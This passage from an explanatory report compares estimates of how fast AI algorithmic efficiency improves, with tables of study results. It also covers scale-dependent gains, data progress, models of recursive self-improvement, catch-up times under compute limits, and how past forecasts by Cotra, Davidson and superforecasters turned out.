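| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Training to AlexNet's accuracy (catch-up) | 1.7× | None given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Language models' initial training on text | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.4× |
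| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Up to 2025 | Mostly initial training | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| MIRI, median | 2023–2025 | Catch-up on ten tests | 16× | 2× to 30,000× across levels |
| MIRI, weighted average | 2023–2025 | Catch-up on ten tests | 57× | As above |
| Scher's overall judgment | 2023–2026 | Catch-up | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main fit | Up to 2025 | Most capable models on 38 tests | 6× | 1× to 50× |
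| The same, regression | Up to 2025 | All models, compute and time together | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| The same, lines | Up to 2025 | Catch-up on 38 tests | 10× | 2× to 400× across levels |
| The same, all models pooled | Up to 2025 | Most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| Anson Ho's best guess | Early 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

These estimates are not independent. Anson Ho led two of the studies and made the best guess. Scher and the 2025 study both relied on Epoch AI's figures for training compute, so an error in those figures could affect most of the recent estimates.

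### Why the estimates differ

A handful of models can greatly change the slope of Scher's lines. For one level of ability, his line implied that the compute needed fell 30,000-fold a year. When he used only the compute figures Epoch AI was most confident in, his estimates ranged from 1.15-fold to 19,400-fold a year. Ho and colleagues give a more extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar abilities and about five times less training compute. A line through those two models implies a yearly improvement of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold.

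A commenter on Scher's post argued that the method was unreliable because its results varied so widely. Scher replied that he had little confidence in the exact number, but that even the lower results were generally above his old estimate of threefold. He also thought the 2025 study was wrong to treat its own lines as less reliable than its main fit, since the main fit took k from only three families of models.

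The commenter also suspected that two models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, had produced most of the result. Many people believe that their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could match them with much less compute. When Scher repeated the analysis without both models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim, but still thought the drop in the average was large for what was probably the effect of one model. The median is the better summary, since a few extreme slopes hardly affect it.

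Missing and mistaken compute figures can also distort the estimates. Scher's lines follow the lowest compute at each level, so a figure that is much too low can set the trend. One that is too high usually has no effect unless it belongs to the first model on the line. An early version of his analysis put the fall at about 200-fold a year because of a couple of wrong entries in the database. He corrected those, but any smaller errors of the same kind would still make progress look too fast.

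Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic often don't publish their training compute, so many of the best models are missing from the data. Scher thought that OpenAI's o1 had probably reached Grok 3's level first, perhaps with less compute. Including o1 would make the line at that level less steep. The commenter expected omitting models to understate progress more often than overstate it, because the closed models are probably among the most efficient, but nobody can settle this without the companies' figures.

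Post-training accounts for some of the gap between the older and newer estimates. The 2024 study deliberately excludes it, while the newer estimates include the abilities that post-training adds but usually not the compute it uses. Scher thought post-training used less than 10% as much compute as initial training for most models in his data, though Grok 4 used far more.

Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. Spread over two years, that gain multiplies the yearly rate of progress by about 3.2. If initial training was already becoming three times as efficient each year, the overall rate would be nearly tenfold a year, even if nothing else had sped up. The rate would fall again unless developers found another improvement of similar size.

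The commenter also raised the problem that reasoning models shift some of the compute behind their abilities from training to use. In Scher's comparison of the two Qwen models, the newer one produced about seven times as many tokens on the index. Scher compared reasoning to the transformer, which everybody counts as algorithmic progress, and argued that the extra running cost is usually small compared with the budget of anyone who might misuse a model. Both points are reasonable, but a forecaster who counts the whole gain as a saving in training compute should also allow for the extra compute needed to run the model.

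Training models for well-known tests, which is also a problem in the price studies, would make newer models look more efficient than they are for other work. Scher accepted this as an important limitation. To look for the effect, Ho and colleagues compared tests on which major AI companies had reported scores with tests on which they had not. Models did slightly better on the first group, by 0.12 units of ability, but the difference could be due to chance.

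With their value of k, 0.12 units corresponds to about a factor of two in training compute. If the effect is real, it is much too small to explain a 16-fold fall every year, but it would matter when comparing two models released a year apart. The comparison is also crude, because companies can train for a kind of question without reporting a score on that particular test.

The difference between catch-up and frontier progress probably explains part of the remaining gap. Scher kept distilled models in his data because followers use them to catch up. In their 2025 study, Ho and colleagues removed the distilled models they could identify, because the training totals for these models leave out the larger model's compute. When they included these models again, their main estimate was still about fivefold. But this is weak evidence about distillation, because the estimate tracks the most capable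 models, and distilled models are usually smaller and less capable.

Scher and the commenter disagreed less than their argument suggested. Scher predicted that within a year, a developer would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, with 20 times less training compute. The commenter's central forecast was about 13 times less, though they thought this figure would overstate catch-up progress in the sense that mattered. Both thought a threefold reduction was too low an estimate for catch-up.

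### Estimates in 2026

In February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess was that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Unlike the older estimate, his covers all training compute, including post-training. He based it on the studies above, and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". He trusted the general conclusion, that the requirement falls several-fold a year, because different methods had all supported it.

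He also compared GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, which used about as much training compute but did far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. From the relationship between compute and scores for other GPT models, he inferred progress of two- to fivefold a year. This comparison avoids the problem of fitting a line through record-holders, but it relies on one test and one model, which may have learned from larger models.

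Forecasts vary considerably across this range. If an ability requires ten orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's models use, and training compute keeps growing at its recent rate, the ability would arrive in about ten years at the slow end of Ho's interval, six at his best guess and four at the fast end.

Several sources roughly agree on the threefold figure, which some people find makes it more convincing, but the sources measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, lists three, with halving times between six and eight months. The 2024 study covers the initial training of models up to 2023. The figure of about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is an informal guess. Gundlach and colleagues derived their threefold figure from the prices of open-weight models, so it concerns the cost of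 running models. It offers some indirect support, since Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to train and to run image classifiers had fallen at similar rates, but nobody has shown that this holds for language models.

Papers published later in 2026 mostly reused these numbers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on progress beyond human-level AI, mentions the sixfold estimate but assumes, more cautiously, that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Training compute accounts for about fourfold of that growth, which leaves only about 2.5-fold for algorithms. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, has entries up to September 2026 but no estimate of the rate newer than Ho's.

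The uncertainty matters most for forecasts in which AI improves its own algorithms on a fixed supply of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled this loop and estimated how many times efficiency doubles with each doubling of cumulative research effort. The loop can sustain itself only if that number is above one. The central estimate was 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The loop also requires AI to take over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough, and the data supported this condition more strongly.

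The loop became self-sustaining in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. It never did so in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, versus 24% for all other inputs combined. The exact probabilities deserve little weight, because the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. The ranking of the uncertainties is more useful, since published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of more than ten.

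More estimates of the same kind may not help much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that current estimates assume a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, and calls for measurements at several sizes to test this.

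## Whether algorithmic gains depend on larger training runs, and what follows

If better algorithms save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, then part of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress came from training runs getting larger. That part would stop if the runs stopped growing.

### Parallel and steeper curves

For each training method, a model's ability can be plotted as a curve that rises with training compute, shown on a logarithmic scale. Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's newsletter that a new method can improve on an old one in two ways. It may shift the whole curve to the left, so that if it needs a third of the old method's compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, it also needs a third at 10²⁵. Or its curve may be steeper, so that the proportion of compute it saves grows with the size of the run. Such a method might save two-thirds of the compute in a small run and 99%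 in a large one.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, shows in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* how a steeper curve can mislead. Suppose that in 2018 developers switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, and that nobody improves transformers between then and 2025. Suppose also that transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the size of 2018's models and 10N times as efficient at the size of 2025's. A researcher who measures efficiency against the LSTM would still record a tenfold gain over the seven years, or nearly 40% a year, because the models got bigger.

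In symbols, the two terms of the forecast become:

efficiency gain = A × C^s

effective compute = C × A × C^s = A × C^(1+s)

C is training compute, A is the quality of the methods, and s sets how quickly their advantage grows with the size of the training run. If the curves are parallel, s is zero and compute appears once, but if s is above zero, compute also appears inside the efficiency gain. Multiplying compute by the efficiency gain still describes the past correctly, as long as the forecaster measures everything against the old method. The forecaster goes wrong by reducing the future growth of compute without also reducing the growth of efficiency.

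### The evidence from small experiments

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested whether this had happened with language models. They began with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They swapped the modern components of a small transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, for older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error.

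Most of the components made little difference. A newer way of encoding word positions cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and moving normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, cut it by a factor of 1.87. Different learning-rate schedules changed it by less than 5%. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from LSTMs to early transformers, gave a predicted total gain of 21.7, but the actual gain from the LSTM to the modern transformer was only 7.9. Old components may work less well in a modern network than in the networks they were designed for, in which case testing them one at a time exaggerates the gain from replacing each one.

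Gundlach and colleagues then used published estimates to account for three improvements they had not tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. This brought the total gain to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for roughly the same period, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

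To see whether size could explain it, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. They fitted each family with a curve:

L − E = k × C^(−α)

The exponent α sets how fast the avoidable part of a model's error falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's error falls faster. In an early version of the study, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. In the current version, the figures are 7.9 and 29 at about the same levels of performance. By a rough calculation from the exponents, the advantage grows about 2.4-fold each time the transformer's compute grows tenfold.

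They also tested a transformer without four of the improvements researchers had made since 2017. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so those improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

The other change that depended on size was a correction to how developers divided additional compute between larger models and more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised putting most of it into larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla work of 2022 showed that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally. Both rules give similar results at the small sizes OpenAI had studied, but the older one wastes more and more compute as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this waste from the Chinchilla scaling law, without running new experiments.

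The following totals come from extending all these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the assumed budget of a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the gain. Published summaries often give a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, which comes from the early version and applies to a training budget of about 10²³ FLOP. Much of the difference may come from that larger budget, since the current curves also give a total above 10,000-fold when extended to 10²³ FLOP. The current total equals about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, and still differs from Ho and colleagues' estimate by a factor of 6.5.

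The main weakness is that the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a figure for 10²³ extends the curves over five orders of magnitude. Varying the measured difference between the two exponents by 25% either way gives 2023 totals from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves still match the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two size-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout that range, so their large share is better supported than the total. But researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs, and the same effort might reveal settings that make the LSTM's curve steeper.

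Evidence from other studies is mixed. Transformers also had a steeper curve than LSTMs in earlier work on speech, but several comparisons of other designs found little difference in slope. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that mixture-of-experts designs also help more in larger runs. It cites estimates of a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, compared with the constant twofold gain in the table. If either is right, size matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues calculated. However, some changes may help small models more than large ones. Filtering out poor training text helps small models, but there is evidence that it eventually harms large ones.

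The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers use as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of these models rises by 63% a year, but it stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers.

A forecast that starts from 2020, as Davidson's does, may count the advantage of transformers over LSTMs twice if it uses the usual threefold yearly gain, which is estimated from data going back to 2012. Transformers were already the standard design by 2020, so the starting point includes their advantage.

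### Core algorithms, engineering and data

Byrnes thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, have raised training efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He allows up to threefold for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5-fold for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and about twofold for changes they left out. His estimate excludes methods that let models handle long texts, which he considers important but cannot quantify. He warns that he has never trained a language model and wrote the post quickly.

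Byrnes's estimate is far below Amodei's 2025 guess of "maybe ~4x/year". That rate would compound to a gain of about 16,000-fold over the roughly seven years Amodei had worked on transformers, which Byrnes finds impossible to believe. Amodei was describing the current rate and thought progress had sped up, so he did not claim a gain that large. Byrnes argues that the context still implies at least 3,000-fold.

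Byrnes suspects that Amodei includes engineering work that a forecaster would already have counted as growth in compute. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity, then fall to 40% after buying more chips, because larger numbers of chips are harder to coordinate. If its engineers bring the figure back to 60%, the company may see a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but an outside forecaster would see only more chips, used as well as before. The same double counting can occur when engineers adapt training to a new chip that works faster with less precise numbers, because the chip's price-performance already includes the higher speed.

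Amodei's guess of fourfold may include gains from both efficiency and hardware, since he first noted that an earlier estimate of 1.68-fold a year did not take "efficiency and hardware into account". A forecaster who multiplies his figure by the growth of compute could therefore count some of the same improvement twice, even if every algorithm saves the same proportion of compute whatever the size of the training run.

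Byrnes checked his view against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train. OpenAI's training run for GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests dividing this into four parts:

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (core algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering for particular chips) × 8 (better data)

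Only the first factor has much outside evidence, from Epoch AI's finding that FLOP per dollar grew about 30% a year. Byrnes chose the others to show that his view could fit the total, so nanochat does not confirm them. The example is more useful for showing how much the annual rate depends on what is counted. The whole 600-fold fall works out to 2.5-fold a year, core algorithms and data together to 1.7-fold, and core algorithms alone to less than 1.3-fold.

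Better data is the largest factor in Byrnes's breakdown, and Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that it explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Developers now filter their text heavily, choose the mixture carefully, and use existing models to write material for the tasks they want a new model to perform. They also pay experts for such material, and one supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue. Millidge accepts that algorithms in the narrow sense have recently begun to matter more, and mentions reinforcement learning, new designs from DeepSeek and Google, and Muon, a new method of adjusting parameters. But he thinks data matters to reinforcement learning too, since the method began to work only once earlier training had made models good enough to succeed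 at some of the tasks.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea directly. They trained small models on different combinations of publicly available training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Changing both together raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, compared with the 44-fold gain expected if the two were fully independent. Multiplying the separate gains therefore overstates the total, as it did in the ablation experiments.

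Patel and Han doubt that data would lead by as much in large models. A small model has little capacity and needs carefully chosen text, while a large one may learn more from a bigger, messier collection. Many of the changes in the newer recipes also stopped large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, which Patel and Han consider a bigger achievement than saving compute. Experiments with small models don't measure this benefit, because the old recipe still works at that size. No amount of extra compute would make up the difference in a run where the old recipe fails completely.

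Ho accepts part of Millidge's argument. He finds it hard to believe that changes in design alone could explain a tenfold gain every year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2. To him, the most convincing part of the data explanation is distillation and other training on text written by models. But some studies that tried to exclude models trained this way still found very fast progress, so he isn't sure this accounts for the gains.

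He also doubts that larger training runs explain all the gains. The early version of Gundlach and colleagues' study implied gains of about 2.2-fold a year, far below his own best guess of tenfold. Models also kept improving in the year before he wrote, even though training compute grew little. Better data can explain that improvement, but a steeper curve can't. Both explanations may be partly right, and better data could itself make the curve steeper.

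### If training runs stop growing

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. The size of the effect depends on s. Suppose, for example, that efficiency has risen threefold a year while compute grew fivefold, and that s is 0.39, the value implied by the two exponents for transformers and LSTMs. Compute growth then accounts for a factor of 5^0.39, or about 1.9, of the yearly gain, and everything else accounts for the remaining factor of 1.6.

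If spending stopped growing and training runs grew only because chips improved, at 49% a year, effective compute would grow about 2.8-fold a year. A forecaster who still assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year would expect 4.5-fold growth. An ability that needed ten more orders of magnitude of effective compute would be about 22 years away at the slower rate, instead of 15.

Forethought makes a similar comparison with the early version of the study. Efficiency rises about 21,400-fold when compute follows its historical growth, but only 155-fold when compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling time lengthens from about 7 months to about 13. Most of the 155-fold gain still comes from the transformer, so without another comparable change, progress at fixed compute would be much slower than the 13-month doubling time suggests.

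Smaller budgets could also make new methods harder to find. A method that improves faster with scale may look no better than the existing one in a small experiment, or even worse, and researchers may drop it before trying it in a large run. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2. The reverse also happens. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also expect algorithmic progress to slow when compute growth slows, but in their model this is because researchers can run fewer experiments.

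These arguments apply less to data. A company with a fixed number of chips can still filter its text better, pay more experts and build better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. But the gains Patel and Han measured came mostly from selecting better parts of the same web crawl, and developers can improve a fixed collection only so far. The forum post that shared Millidge's essay, *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, predicts that developers will run out of data between 2028 and 2031 and that progress will then slow.

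Past progress may also understate future gains. Forethought suggests that each level of compute makes a different set of improvements possible. Researchers might then have many more improvements left to find if compute stopped growing at 10³² FLOP than if it stopped at 10²⁷, and they might keep finding them for years afterward. There is no evidence about improvements at sizes nobody has reached, so this mainly widens the range of possible outcomes.

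### Whether automated research could feed on itself

Whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress on a fixed supply of chips depends largely on the returns to research, r, which Tadepalli put at 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research multiplies efficiency by 2^r.

A simple case shows why the threshold for acceleration is 1. Suppose that AI does all the research and that doubling its efficiency lets a company do research twice as fast on the same chips. Each new doubling of total research requires twice as much work as the last. If r is 1, research is also twice as fast by then, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, research is four times as fast and the next doubling takes half as long. If r is 0.5, research is only 1.4 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long. (This simple version treats the efficiency of training models and of running them as the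 same thing, although they can improve at different rates.)

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* how to estimate r from past data. When growth is steady, r equals the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of chips about 3.3-fold. The table assumes, for illustration, that research effort has grown threefold a year. The last column removes the share of the efficiency gain that would come from fivefold growth in training compute if s were 0.39.

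| Measured yearly gain in efficiency | r if research produced all of it | r after removing the effect of larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 10× | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Ho points out that earlier estimates of r used the threefold rate, so they are too low if the true rate is tenfold. He thinks they should then rise several-fold, though by the formula above they would about double. But the earlier estimates also counted gains from training larger models as gains from research, which makes them too high. In the table, correcting for this pushes r below the threshold at the slower rate but not at the faster one. Ho concluded that a self-sustaining acceleration was less likely than he had believed, though not impossible. He gives about a 15% chance that software efficiency could improve by five orders of magnitude in a single year.

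A high r is not enough if better models do little to speed up research. The economists therefore multiply three quantities:

returns to research × increase in research effort from better models × increase in ability from better algorithms > 1

They measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on a scale where a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points. Given their estimates of the other two quantities, progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate, from company reports of how much AI helps their engineers, that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is below the threshold but has been rising.

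The threshold depends on r, and therefore on the same uncertain measurements of algorithmic progress. If r were twice as high as they assumed, the threshold would fall to a little over 7%, and the current figure would already exceed it. The calculation also assumes that algorithms help equally at every size. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of them call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate predates METR's report that AI had helped Anthropic improve its models nearly twice as fast.

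Even if progress accelerates, the acceleration may be temporary. Suppose training consists of two processes that use the same amount of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's compute use to zero would double overall efficiency, and then the gains would stop. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, software that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. The economists expect AI to help most with problems like this, where a computer can quickly check whether a change works.

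*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) models the common view that AI agents find only the easiest improvements by comparing an agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible gives some evidence about this view. In the contest, 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, so each contributed about 4% on average, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. Many small improvements can therefore add up at a fixed size. But when METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version to work on, they contributed little.

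If most progress comes from data, the need for larger training runs may be less of an obstacle to automated AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted by Patel and Han, notes that automated researchers could have made many of the past improvements in data by trial and error. They would have changed the text, trained a small model and checked whether it did better. Ho thinks AI might improve itself mainly by building better reinforcement learning tasks.

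Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration but not prevent it.

### How soon others can match an ability

If algorithms help more in larger runs, developers with small budgets gain less from them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms for 10¹⁶ FLOP training runs may have become only about 20 times as efficient over a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give in that time. Leading developers, whose runs were much larger, gained far more from the same discoveries.

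It also matters whether the leader already uses those discoveries. A smaller company cannot catch up with a large transformer by switching to transformers. It needs something the leader did not have when training the model, such as a newer algorithm, better data or the outputs of the leader's model to train on. The table shows how long a company with a hundredth of the leader's training compute would take to match a model the leader has just trained, if the company's compute does not grow.

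| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to match the leader's model |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Byrnes's estimate for core algorithms) | 18 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 2 years |
| 16-fold (MIRI's median for catch-up) | 1.7 years |

Recent experience fits the faster rates better. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months and, according to Epoch AI, with less training compute. MIRI's rates come from models that matched the performance of earlier ones. The experiments that suggest slow progress at small sizes left out most post-training and learning from a larger model's outputs. Followers can use a leading model's outputs even if the leader's algorithms work best in large runs. They may catch up more slowly if the leader keeps its best model private or stops others from collecting the model's outputs.

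The same disagreement affects proposals to limit the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement would set a maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, after five years a run at the limit could match what originally required 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The agreement would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, a restriction its drafters call controversial. Forethought argues that if most algorithmic gains depend on larger runs, the limit would stay effective for longer and there would be less need to restrict research. That argument is less convincing for abilities that already exist in a larger model, because developers could still use its outputs to train smaller ones.

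*AI 2040* proposes letting the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while trying to slow algorithmic progress. Forethought thinks this would be hard to achieve, because larger runs make the best methods easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 in training runs of today's size, and researchers would be unlikely to overlook it.

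## How past forecasts of these trends turned out

Some forecasts by Cotra, Davidson and the tournament's superforecasters can now be checked, and the table compares them with current estimates. Davidson's figures are settings from the interactive version of his model. Several of the growth rates describe periods that run to 2050 or 2100, so a few years of data can provide evidence against them, but not conclusive evidence.

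| Quantity | Cotra (2020) | Superforecasters (2022) | Davidson (2023) | Current estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | – | 7 × 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸, depending on the definition |
| Yearly growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.3× | 1.2× | – | 1.5× since 2023 |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | – | About $400 million (GPT-4.5) |
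| Yearly growth in that cost | About 4× at first, 1.3× after 2025 | 1.1× | 1.9× | 3.5× since 2020, 2.4× since 2016 |
| Compute of the largest run (cost × FLOP per dollar) | 4 × 10²⁶ in 2025 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2024 | – | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4, 2025) |
| Yearly algorithmic progress | 1.2× to 1.4× | 1.5× (ImageNet only) | 1.3× | Usually 3×, but disputed |

### Chips and spending

Cotra came close on the size of the largest training run. Her budget of $1 billion would have bought 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the price she assumed in 2020, and xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. Two errors partly cancelled out: GPT-4.5 cost OpenAI less than half of her $1 billion, but a dollar bought more computation than she had expected. With the same budget and her 2022 correction to the price, she would have predicted a run nearly eight times the size of Grok 4's.

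Cotra also expected spending to rise sooner than it did. She forecast that someone would spend $20 million on a training run by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and an early Epoch AI estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, was about $50 million. Her figures also covered unreleased models, so her forecast may have been closer than this comparison suggests.

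The outcome for FLOP per dollar depends on what the buyer pays for. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A company that rents one for $2 an hour and uses 40% of its capacity gets 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. A company that buys the chip for $26,000 and counts its full theoretical output over five years gets 6 × 10¹⁸, excluding the cost of the server, building and electricity.

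Cotra based her 2020 figure on rental prices and the use of about a third of a chip's capacity, so the lower number is the fairer test, and her figure was too low by less than a factor of two. Tournament participants forecast the lowest price of a given processing speed, which is closer to the higher number. Compared with that number, the superforecasters' estimate was too low by a factor of about eight. Some of this gap may come from Hadshar's conversion of price per unit of speed into FLOP per dollar, which depends on how long a chip lasts.

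The superforecasters did worse on spending. GPT-4.5 cost about 11 times their median forecast for 2024 and nearly six times the top of their 90% range. OpenAI had probably already spent more than that median on GPT-4 in 2022, although outsiders did not know it yet. The tournament's experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters but lowered them after discussion, which made them less accurate.

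The forecasters were working before ChatGPT, but some evidence for higher spending was already public. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it as computing. Researchers had also found that the compute used in the largest runs was doubling about every six months. If chips improve by about 30% a year, that pace requires spending to triple each year. If spending had tripled each year from the $10 million that one team took as the current cost, it would have reached about $160 million by the end of 2024. That figure is still too low, but by a factor of 2.5 instead of 11.

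Cotra's forecast for spending after 2025 has barely been tested. She expected the cost of the largest training run to grow by only about a third each year and to reach $100 billion in 2040. If the cost keeps growing at even the slower of Epoch AI's two rates, it will reach that level around 2030. Her success so far covers the period in which she expected fast growth, so it is little evidence for the slowdown she expected next.

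### The tournament's results and shorter forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) summarises how participants did. It gives outcomes for four AI benchmarks but none for chip prices, training costs or ImageNet efficiency, so Epoch AI's estimates remain the best check on forecasts of those three.

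Both groups had underestimated AI on all four benchmarks, the superforecasters by more.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

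The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology does not explain these results. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

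Across all the resolved questions, individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Using a group's median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not clearly beat the rule. Extending the trend would also have helped with training costs, but for the opposite reason, since those costs were changing fast and the forecasters expected them to stop changing.

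The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these short-run questions and their estimates of existential risk by 2100, so that accuracy gives little guidance about whose long-range risk estimates to trust. It did not report the same test for forecasts of when AI will arrive. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

Another group of forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in a survey was mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research and development. Epoch AI describes the typical participant, with some simplification, as a junior AI professional who expects human-level AI by 2040. These forecasters worked in the field and were looking only a short way ahead, and it is unclear from the result which helped more.

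The pace assumed in *AI 2027* also looks reasonable so far. Its time-horizon forecast started with a doubling time of 4.5 months at 80% reliability. METR's results up to April 2026 imply 4.2 months since 2023, although at 50% reliability. The disputed assumption that doublings get faster is much harder to test. After a year, the accelerating curve would produce about 3 doublings and a constant pace about 2.7, a difference too small for METR's measurements to detect. The OpenAI data that Naam cites are less favourable to the forecast.

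### Effective compute, expected and measured

In February 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, graded Cotra and Davidson on how fast they had expected effective compute to grow. By his account, they expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. He relied on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model, which compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's data and projections.

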